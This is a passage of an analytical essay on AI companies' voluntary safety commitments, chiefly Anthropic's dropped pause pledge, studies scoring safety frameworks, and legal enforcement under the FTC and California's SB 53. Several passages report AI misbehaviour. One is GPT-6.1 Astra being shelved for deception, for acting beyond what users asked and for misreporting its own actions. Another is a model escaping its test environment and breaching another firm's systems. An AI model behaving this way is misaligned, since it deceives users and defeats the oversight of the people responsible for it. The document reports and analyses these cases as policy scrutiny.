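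A more careful reader in 2023 would have found further support for the strong reading. Anthropic said in a footnote on page 5 that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would ignore rivals' language models when measuring how much risk its own added. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it would use the emergency exception only in consultation with governments, and would make the case for doing so in public as far as possible. The 2023 text was therefore almost as strong as the impression people took from it.

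The gap widened in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with the competitor clause. It no longer promised to consult governments first, only to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic's change log describes eleven of the update's "most notable changes", but not the competitor clause. It also presents the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy" without adequate safeguards. Anyone who relied on the change log would have concluded that the pledge was intact.

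Other qualifications were in the main text rather than in footnotes. Page 11 of version 2.1, under a heading about restricting deployment, covered the case where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then approve interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, if these gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic thought that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". It would still pause training of any model at least as capable as that one until the company met the security standard.

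We can see where the conditions appear in the text, but we can only guess how their placement affects readers. The seven reporters who left out the competitor clause may have missed it in the footnote, or they may have seen it and cut it for space.

### What Anthropic's employees said

Specialists could raise their doubts with Anthropic's staff, and some got very firm answers. The best-documented exchange took place in writing in 2023, and Mowshowitz quotes much of it. A critic objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee who works on AI safety, replied that "it seems clear that you just haven't read Anthropic's RSP". He quoted the pause sentence, pointed out that it was "in big bold font on the second page", and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes".

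Hubinger had a good case on the narrow question, because the 2023 policy did set out when test results would lead to a pause. The critic had a stronger case about what would let Anthropic continue, since the company had not yet defined the level after ASL-3. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Hubinger did not mention that Anthropic could rewrite the conditions. He later accepted that the existing security conditions were a relatively weak commitment to pause, though he thought there was a reasonable chance they would cause one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

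After Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never change. His words in 2023 are consistent with this. But someone who heard an employee say that the company had committed to pausing, and scold people for doubting it, would hardly expect the company to delete the commitment.

Habryka says such conversations were routine, and that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He also recalls employees saying that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. Karnofsky, he says, was an exception and always described a lower level of commitment.

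Karnofsky could not recall hearing such promises. He was surprised that, apart from the quotation from Hubinger, critics had offered so few specifics about who had promised what.

Some of the same people thought this had happened before. Ruben Bloom, another participant in these debates, recalls that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him the company "commits to not push the frontier", meaning that it would not build more capable models than its rivals had. They offered this as a reason to worry less about a safety-minded company joining the AI race. In 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as ahead of its competitors. People who complained could point to little in writing beyond a line in a company blog post about not wishing to speed up progress in capabilities.

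Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may never strictly have promised this, and that "a lot of telephone games" may have been involved. But he says the company should have known what people believed, since some were making major life decisions because of it, and he saw no sign that anyone tried to correct them. A less damning explanation, which could also be true, is that people who were frightened of an AI race badly wanted one responsible company to exist and turned vague remarks into promises.

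| What people say they heard | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy states clearly when Anthropic will pause | Hubinger's written comments from 2023 | Documented |
| The policy binds Anthropic to a mast | Habryka, on more than a dozen conversations | Recollection |
| Anthropic will pause if it can't withstand state-backed hackers | Habryka, on conversations with employees | Recollection |
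| Anthropic will not push the frontier | Bloom and others, on conversations with employees | Recollection, plus one weaker written line |

The earlier episode may have made the pause commitment look stronger by comparison. Bloom says that once Anthropic had abandoned the idea of staying behind the frontier, "the story for Anthropic's safety was the RSP". Unlike a remark at a party, the RSP was public, written and approved by the board.

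Beller's experiment may explain why these specialists were so angry. In his analysis, a promise binds the speaker once the other person has done his part, so Henry owes Bob help only after Bob lends the bike. Habryka believes that employees gained "social license to work at Anthropic" because people like him accepted their assurances and stopped objecting. If that is right, the specialists had already done their part, while most newspaper readers had given Anthropic nothing in return for its pledge.

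### What drops out in retelling

People dropped conditions from the pause commitment nearly every time they restated it. The table shows how it changed from the 2023 policy to Sanders's letter and the coverage of that letter.

| Who restated it | Condition for a pause | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Anthropic's ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow the safety procedures for the model's level | Nothing, though the exception comes eight pages later |
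| Anthropic, to the British government, 2023 | The same | The emergency exception, in that passage |
| Jared Kaplan, February 2026 | None, only "unilateral commitments" | The trigger, the procedures and the exception |
| Wall Street Journal headline, February 2026 | None, only "AI Safety Commitments" | The pause as well |
| Sanders, August 2026 | Anthropic's ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow "safety procedures" | The level of the model, the exception and the withdrawal in February |
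| Axios, on the letter | AI systems become too risky to control safely | The procedures, and the differences between three companies |
| Senator Sanders's office, in a later statement | The technology "outpaces its own guardrails" | Any mention of what Anthropic must fail to do |

Kaplan, Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer, told Transformer for *The end of voluntary pauses* that the "general nature of the initial RSP was in terms of unilateral commitments". This was a fair description of the 2023 policy, whose only exception was for an extreme emergency. But a reader could easily think he meant the policy that Anthropic had just replaced, which did contain the competitor clause. Transformer, a specialist publication, wrote that Anthropic no longer promised to pause "if it thinks its models are unsafe". That trigger depends on what the company believes, whereas the 2023 trigger depended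 on whether Anthropic could carry out particular procedures.

In Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), the trigger has become a judgement about the technology itself. This change affects who seems to have broken a promise. If a model escapes from a test, many people would say it has become too risky to control. Under the original wording, the escape would matter only if it showed that Anthropic could not follow its own procedures.

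Kaplan, the headline writer and Sanders each shortened the commitment for a different purpose: Kaplan was explaining a change of approach, the headline writer had room for six words, and Sanders was building a case. Sanders went back to the 2023 policy rather than simply copying the others, and his quotation is fuller than Kaplan's remark or any headline. Conditions can also reappear in later coverage. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, had more reason than most to check Sanders's quotation because it disagrees with him. Its report of his accusation kept the reference to safety procedures and added that Anthropic had withdrawn the statement in February.

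### From specialists to everyone else

Karnofsky defended Anthropic when it published version 3.0 of its policy. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In his 2024 primer, he had openly suggested that companies include "escape clauses" for this situation. But he acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

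His "always" is too generous to the company about rivals, since the 2023 emergency exception was not written for ordinary competitors. His admission carries more weight, because he was defending the new policy and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the old one's effect on people. Williams and Freund, writing from outside the company, similarly say that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and "failed to correct that impression".

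All of these people are specialists. If they misjudged the policy, journalists and policymakers may well have done so too, because they often rely on specialists, but the same doesn't necessarily follow for everyone else. A reporter who called a specialist in 2024 to ask about Anthropic's policy could easily have heard that the company had committed to pause. Reading the whole document would not have settled how strong the commitment was, since people who know every clause still disagree about it.

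The argument is much weaker for the general public. Specialists had private conversations with employees and a history of disappointment with the company. According to Mowshowitz, many specialists also saw such policies as a compromise in which they accepted continued AI development as long as the companies agreed to stop under certain conditions. Most people never made that compromise and had no employee to ask. Not all specialists formed the strong impression, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy.

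The Hubinger exchange is good evidence of what Anthropic allowed close observers to believe, but not of what voters believed. The four causes probably affected different people. Staff assurances went mainly to specialists, and only people who opened the document could have overlooked a footnote. Members of the public mostly encountered shortened versions of the commitment, often labelled a "promise" or "pledge". Someone who saw only CNN's headline that Anthropic had ditched "its core safety promise" would have had no reason to suspect that the promise had ever been conditional.

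## Are the commitments marketing?

Khlaaf spoke of a "veneer of safety" and Landymore of a "safety act", both implying that Anthropic had published its policy largely to look good. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford uses the common term "safety washing" for this practice. His example is Google, which promised in 2018, after its employees protested against a Pentagon project, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took part in a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that seemed to conflict with that promise, and in early 2025 it withdrew the promise, citing competition. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but he thinks companies often make bold promises while people are watching and quietly retreat later, with few consequences for themselves.

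The same argument works well against safety frameworks. A company writes its commitment long before any model can trigger it, so it gives up little at first but immediately gains goodwill and help with recruitment. Later, the company judges its own test results and can rewrite any threshold that has become burdensome.

Anthropic's pause commitment fits this account well. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching its next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing or doing something that would slow the company just as much. Anthropic removed the commitment before it could force that choice. Karnofsky had predicted that a company which "just made the commitment to look good" would abandon it once it became a real constraint. He had less careful companies in mind, but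 a sceptic can apply the same test to Anthropic, his employer.

Some criticisms don't depend on anyone being insincere. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) calls the company's communications "slimy" and says its behaviour doesn't make sense given what its leaders say they believe. It argues that people who build a dangerous technology because they expect to be safer than their rivals must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that make them race.

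Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, so asking what its commitments did is more useful. If a company lost money or its lead over rivals by keeping a commitment, that is some evidence against the marketing reading, although companies spend money on advertising too. If outsiders can't check whether a company has complied, it can take credit for a commitment it hasn't kept. The best evidence against the marketing reading would be something a company would not have done without its commitment.

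### The White House commitments, scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept the eight promises described earlier. They covered all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They warned that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

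They worked in four steps:

1. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the promises themselves. The promise to research risks to society, for example, produced four indicators, one of which asks whether the company takes steps to protect children.
2. They collected what each company had published about its own practices up to 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.
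3. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.
4. They gave each company one point for every indicator it met and turned the total into a percentage.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four points). Apple had been a signatory for only about five months.

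Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The body of the paper also gives the average as 22.9%, which can't be right. Only five companies scored above zero and none met all three indicators, so together they earned at most 10 of 48 points, or 20.8%.) A company that scored zero may have excellent security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues could not see undisclosed practices, and only one of the eight promises required companies to report anything to the public.

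Companies had promised to encourage outsiders to find flaws in their systems, for instance by paying bounties. They averaged 34% on this commitment, the second-worst result, and eight of them scored zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation for these scores, because a company that runs a bounty needs to publicise it to attract reports.

All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards this, since a list of capabilities also works as advertising. OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations. If the commitments are marketing, we would expect this sort of pattern, in which companies do best on the promises that help them sell.

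The scores can also overstate a company's efforts. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them got the full score because they don't make models that generate either. The full score is four points, as many as Apple earned in total. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

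Even a perfect score would not show that a promise had changed anything. The seven companies that signed first had an average score of 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, signing is some evidence of a company's existing habits but very little evidence that the promise affected them. Measuring that effect would require comparing each company's practices before and after it signed, and most companies haven't published enough information to do so.

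### The frameworks, scored

The White House promises contained no capability thresholds, but companies' frontier safety frameworks do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%, if the framework meets the highest possible standard. Firm wording scores higher than "may" or "as appropriate".

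Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossibly high standard alone doesn't explain the low scores. Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | Public evidence of keeping the White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Framework text against high-risk industries (Stelling and colleagues) |
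|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The columns measure different things, and Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% don't show what share of its promises it keeps or how safe it is. But the same two companies lead both columns and the same two come last, which is mild evidence against the idea that the companies with the most detailed frameworks do the least.

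Stelling and colleagues scored the text and took it at face value, so a careless company with a well-written document could outscore a careful one with a thin document. They acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments for the sake of reputation. Companies outside the leading five developers got the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation they offer is that these companies can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored. That framework, from the Emirati AI company G42, came third.

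Their most damaging example concerns xAI. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and the model exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. In August xAI published the final framework, which omitted the thresholds and changed "would" to "may" in several places. This doesn't prove why xAI made the changes, but a company that regarded its thresholds as publicity would probably have behaved the same way.

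The frameworks also score badly on outside scrutiny. None of the 12 companies scored above zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for others to hold it to account, and that vague wording may suit the first purpose. They don't conclude that the documents are publicity. Their view is close to the revisable-policy reading, and the low scores fit both that reading and the marketing one.

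Neither set of scores covers the events of 2026. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. SaferAI's paper, revised in 2026, mentions version 3 of Anthropic's policy, but its scores are for version 2.2, which still contained the pause commitment. Version 3 would probably lose points for dropping that commitment and gain some for its Risk Reports.

### Four costly decisions

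Companies have made sacrifices for safety, but a sacrifice can have nothing to do with a company's published commitments. For four of these sacrifices, the table therefore lists what the company gave up separately from what led to the decision.

| Decision | Reported cost | Link to a published threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic makes Claude harder to jailbreak | Work across many departments, and some annoyed customers | Strong, according to Karnofsky |
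| Anthropic holds back its Mythos models, February to June 2026 | Much of a lead of several months | None given |
| OpenAI slows development, August 2026 | Paused training, and heavier monitoring | Partial; there was also a security incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A release planned for October | None given |

Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak work is the best evidence that a conditional commitment changed what a company did. He believes that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on the subjects it guards most closely. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check conversations for dangerous content, largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams then had to fit the filters into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, handle complaints about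 harmless requests they blocked, and make sure that partners selling Claude ran them too. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy made this work an official one.

Anthropic also accepted the burden of its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary. More than nine months after switching them on as a precaution, and after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company interested only in appearances could have used that uncertainty to say the threshold had not been met.

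This is testimony from an employee who helped to run the policy, and we can't compare Anthropic with a version of itself that had no RSP. But Karnofsky is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, and he thinks the results on security were mixed. The RSP drove work on limiting how fast data can leave the company's network, which makes it harder to steal a large file such as a model's weights. He worries that this work drew attention from duller weaknesses. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met the less demanding interpretation of the ASL-3 security standard without those limits.

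OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 has the clearest link to a named threshold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the possibility that Astra had reached "critical" cybersecurity capability. The company had promised to do roughly that, slow down, in such a case. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

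But OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face incident, and a company whose model has just broken into another firm's systems would probably tighten its security with or without a framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) introduced the pause to TIME's readers as a response to a model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. The threshold may have contributed to the decision, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not expect any leading company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and this episode is the best candidate for a counterexample.

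### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions.

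The decision is hard to dismiss as a publicity exercise. OpenAI confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, and "more deceptive than the last one" is not an attractive description of a product. OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive that aligned with safety, because businesses don't want to buy an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done.

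However, the decision is weak evidence for conditional commitments. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas these tests measured how the model tended to behave. Jain spoke of a "bar", but the reports don't identify a published rule that set it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any leading developer continues a certain kind of training run. It offered some initial guidelines and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI seems to have held the model back by its own judgement, before it had finished writing the standard. That is to its credit, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would obey a written threshold it had come to regret.

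### Amodei's answer to Calvin

On 19 October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over its leaked draft of an AI bill. He also listed nine things that made him doubt the company. Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly and at length about whether the company's conduct matched its reputation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and summarises Amodei's answers.

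| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| A team designing chips; $500 billion of deals for computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on faster AI research | Ordinary business, which began before the call to pace the frontier |
| RSP version 3, without the unilateral pause; a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" | Necessary for flexibility |
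| A letter to Congress playing down hacking by Claude; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the leaked bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. They included supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, backing export controls, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, and standing up to the Pentagon. He also cited detailed safety reports, an essay on AI policy, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He thought his list far outweighed Calvin's.

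Most of these decisions are not connected to a capability threshold. A company could support a law or turn away a customer without publishing a framework. Amodei's biological safeguards are the exception, because Karnofsky traced the same protections to the RSP. In *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says they are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude.

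The delay of Mythos looks most like a conditional commitment in action. Anthropic had the models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it let a small group of partners use them for cyber defence. Amodei said the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He did not estimate the financial loss, and an early release that helped criminals would also have been expensive.

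Anthropic also deleted its pause commitment in February. It gave up its general promise to hold back models that lacked safeguards in the same month that it held one back for that reason. A defender can say that Anthropic's caution never depended on the promise, but a critic can answer that the promise then did little except attract admiration. Amodei attributed the delay to the state of the safeguards, and in Constantin's account he did not mention an RSP threshold.

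Amodei and Calvin each chose the items on their own lists, so counting the items can't settle whether the commitments are marketing. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agrees that the decisions were costly and doesn't regard any of them as a "nefarious scheme". He adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public could not see. If so, the sacrifices were real but less voluntary than they appear.

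### How reputation can constrain a company

Little besides reputation enforces a voluntary commitment, though people who call the commitments marketing usually treat reputation and constraint as alternatives. Karnofsky says the original idea relied on companies working hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly set, not on "ironclad" promises. He thinks most of the RSP's force inside Anthropic came from everyone knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support, and much less from the threat of a pause.

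On this account, even a company that cared nothing about safety would keep a commitment if breaking it would damage its reputation more than keeping it would damage its business. Publicity strengthens the commitment because more people will notice a breach. The "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, in which rivals copy Anthropic's practices, also depends on publicity.

This kind of constraint is weakest when the stakes are highest. A company will keep a filter that inconveniences a few biologists because a scandal would hurt it more. But a pause of a year or more could make it lose its place among the leaders, and embarrassment is unlikely to outweigh that. Anthropic's record is consistent with this limit. It did the jailbreak work but dropped its commitment to pause, and it still ranked well for reputation that May.

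Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, described the RSP as a pledge that Anthropic "would stop building" its tools if it could no longer ensure they were safe. Her colleague Khlaaf called it a veneer. Both could be right, because West was explaining what the policy promised and Khlaaf was saying what she thought it was for.

Wildeford thinks voluntary commitments work only if governments and the public pay attention, which is a problem for people who read them as marketing. If everyone assumes a commitment is publicity, a company gains little by keeping it and loses little by breaking it. In February, Anthropic had less to fear from people who had always thought the RSP was a veneer than from people like Habryka, who had taken its employees at their word.

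## Can a company be held to its commitment in law?

A company that is willing to bear the embarrassment of breaking a commitment may still have to answer to a regulator or a court. Calling a commitment "binding" could mean that the company must keep it, may not change it, or may not mislead anyone about it, and each of these is a separate legal question. At present a company runs the most legal risk when it makes misleading statements and the least when it changes the commitment, because American law largely leaves it free to rewrite its own framework.

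Contract law is of little use for enforcing Anthropic's pause commitment. A court will generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and Anthropic made this one to the public at large. American courts sometimes enforce a promise even without such an exchange, if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Habryka and the other specialists who believed Anthropic's employees might be able to show reasonable reliance, but they would have trouble naming a loss that a judge could measure.

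### Deceptive promises to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, even a voluntary one. Four days after the White House announced the first voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, a legal commentary called *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them. Many of the promises were vague, but the commentary considered two definite enough to act on at once: to test models inside and outside the company, and to report what the models can and can't do. It added that the states have almost identical powers.

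Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC counts what a company implies as well as what it says outright, and it goes by the "net impression" given to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer", as the commentary puts it. That standard would help anyone who read Anthropic's pledge but missed the competitor clause in the footnote.

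The test is harder to apply to a promise about the future. A company misleads people with such a promise if it never meant to keep it, had no good reason to think it could, or goes on advertising the promise after it stops following it. A company that honestly changes its mind and announces the change has probably deceived no one.

The FTC has objected to a company changing its policy after customers had given something up under the old one. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had collected personal data under a promise not to share it, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held. Those customers could not take their data back, whereas a Claude subscriber who disliked Anthropic's February revision could cancel.

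On the public evidence, Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before it had to keep it, and published the new text with its reasons. An investigator would therefore want to know when the company stopped expecting to keep the commitment. Thomas, the Anthropic employee, said that staff could discuss something like the new policy from January 2025. That May, Anthropic repeated the commitment in version 2.2. But Anthropic could have been considering a change without having decided on one. The FTC would also need to show that the commitment was likely to influence people's decisions about Claude.

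Even a successful case might cost a company little at first. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order about future conduct and can seek fines if the company violates it. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over privacy assurances to users of Apple's Safari browser, but only because it was already under an FTC order. According to the commentary, most of the agency's privacy cases end in settlements, so judges have rarely tested its approach. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a frontier safety framework.

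Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, used the state's version of this power on 1 June 2026, when he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint relies on the state's deceptive practices law as well as claims such as negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation. Uthmeier said that OpenAI had ignored safety warnings, "put children at great risk" and misled users about the dangers of ChatGPT, Fortune (2026) reports. His main target is a product that millions of people already use, which makes this a more familiar kind of consumer case than one about a missed capability threshold.

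In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims "personal knowledge" of the defendants' public statements and relies on "information and belief" for everything else. Lawyers use this formula routinely, but it reflects a practical limit on regulators, who can read a company's promise on its website but usually need internal documents to find out whether the company kept it.

### California's SB 53

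California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, comes closest to making a framework binding. Its main duties, in effect since 1 January 2026, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer whose model reached the same abilities with less computing power could fall outside it. The law is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

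California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of the law about frameworks, deals with all three meanings of "binding":

- Keeping the framework: a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one.
- Changing it: the developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
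- Misdescribing it: the developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework. It may not make one about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, either.

A company is legally required to follow its framework, but it decides what the framework commits it to. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including security, outside assessment and the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". California sets no minimum threshold and does not require a framework to include a commitment to pause. A company with an ambitious framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a modest framework.

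The public also has no right to advance notice of a change. The 30 days start when the change is made, so a company can explain it afterwards, much as Anthropic's own rules allow. The section requires the company to give a justification but sets no standard for its quality.

The law's ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that were made "in good faith" and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception applies only to that ban, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be penalized for not following it, though its good faith might reduce the penalty.

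California also requires a large developer to publish a report on a new model by the day it releases the model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. The British parliamentarians who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro wanted almost exactly this. A 22-day delay like Google's would probably break the California rule today, although Google might argue that an "experimental" release doesn't count.

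Members of the public can't sue under the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that the state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

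Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported both sides in Fortune. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Altman had said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

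OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement.

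Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The Midas Project has the stronger argument on that last point. If a company can decide what its framework means on release day, in a document about the model it wants to release, the duty to comply with the framework doesn't constrain it much. If the safety report materially changed the framework rather than explaining it, OpenAI was also legally required to publish the revised version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders had little evidence on the main question, which was whether the model had the kind of autonomy that OpenAI said was necessary.

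The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint is therefore still an allegation. On the day the article appeared, Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. In his summary, a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". This fairly describes how the statute treats the three questions.

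### Anthropic's other framework

Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 began requiring companies to follow their frameworks. But Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet its legal duties. When announcing it, Anthropic wrote that the RSP "will remain our voluntary safety policy", even where it went beyond the law or differed from it. Anthropic makes the same distinction on its voluntary commitments page, which it updated in July 2026.

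| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| First published | September 2023 | December 2025 |
| Purpose, according to Anthropic | Voluntary safety policy | Compliance with SB 53 and other regulatory requirements |
| Risks Anthropic lists | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
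| California's duty to comply | Does not apply, if Anthropic's division holds | Applies |
| California's ban on misleading statements | Applies to statements about catastrophic risk or its management | Applies |

The two lists of risks overlap only partly. Automated research is on the RSP's list but not the compliance framework's, so the measures that its threshold triggers, such as closer logging of internal AI work, seem to be required only by the voluntary policy. Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold. Cyber offence is on the compliance framework's list but is not one of the RSP's thresholds.

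There is a sensible justification for Anthropic keeping its voluntary policy separate. If a company could be fined for missing any target it published, it would have a reason to publish only easy ones. A separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher, but also leaves it free to withdraw its most admired promises without having to justify itself to California. No court appears to have decided whether a company can keep a safety policy outside the statute just by calling it voluntary.

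In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for making sure that commitments to transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and reporting on new models, "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. About ten weeks later, Anthropic openly abandoned its pause commitment.

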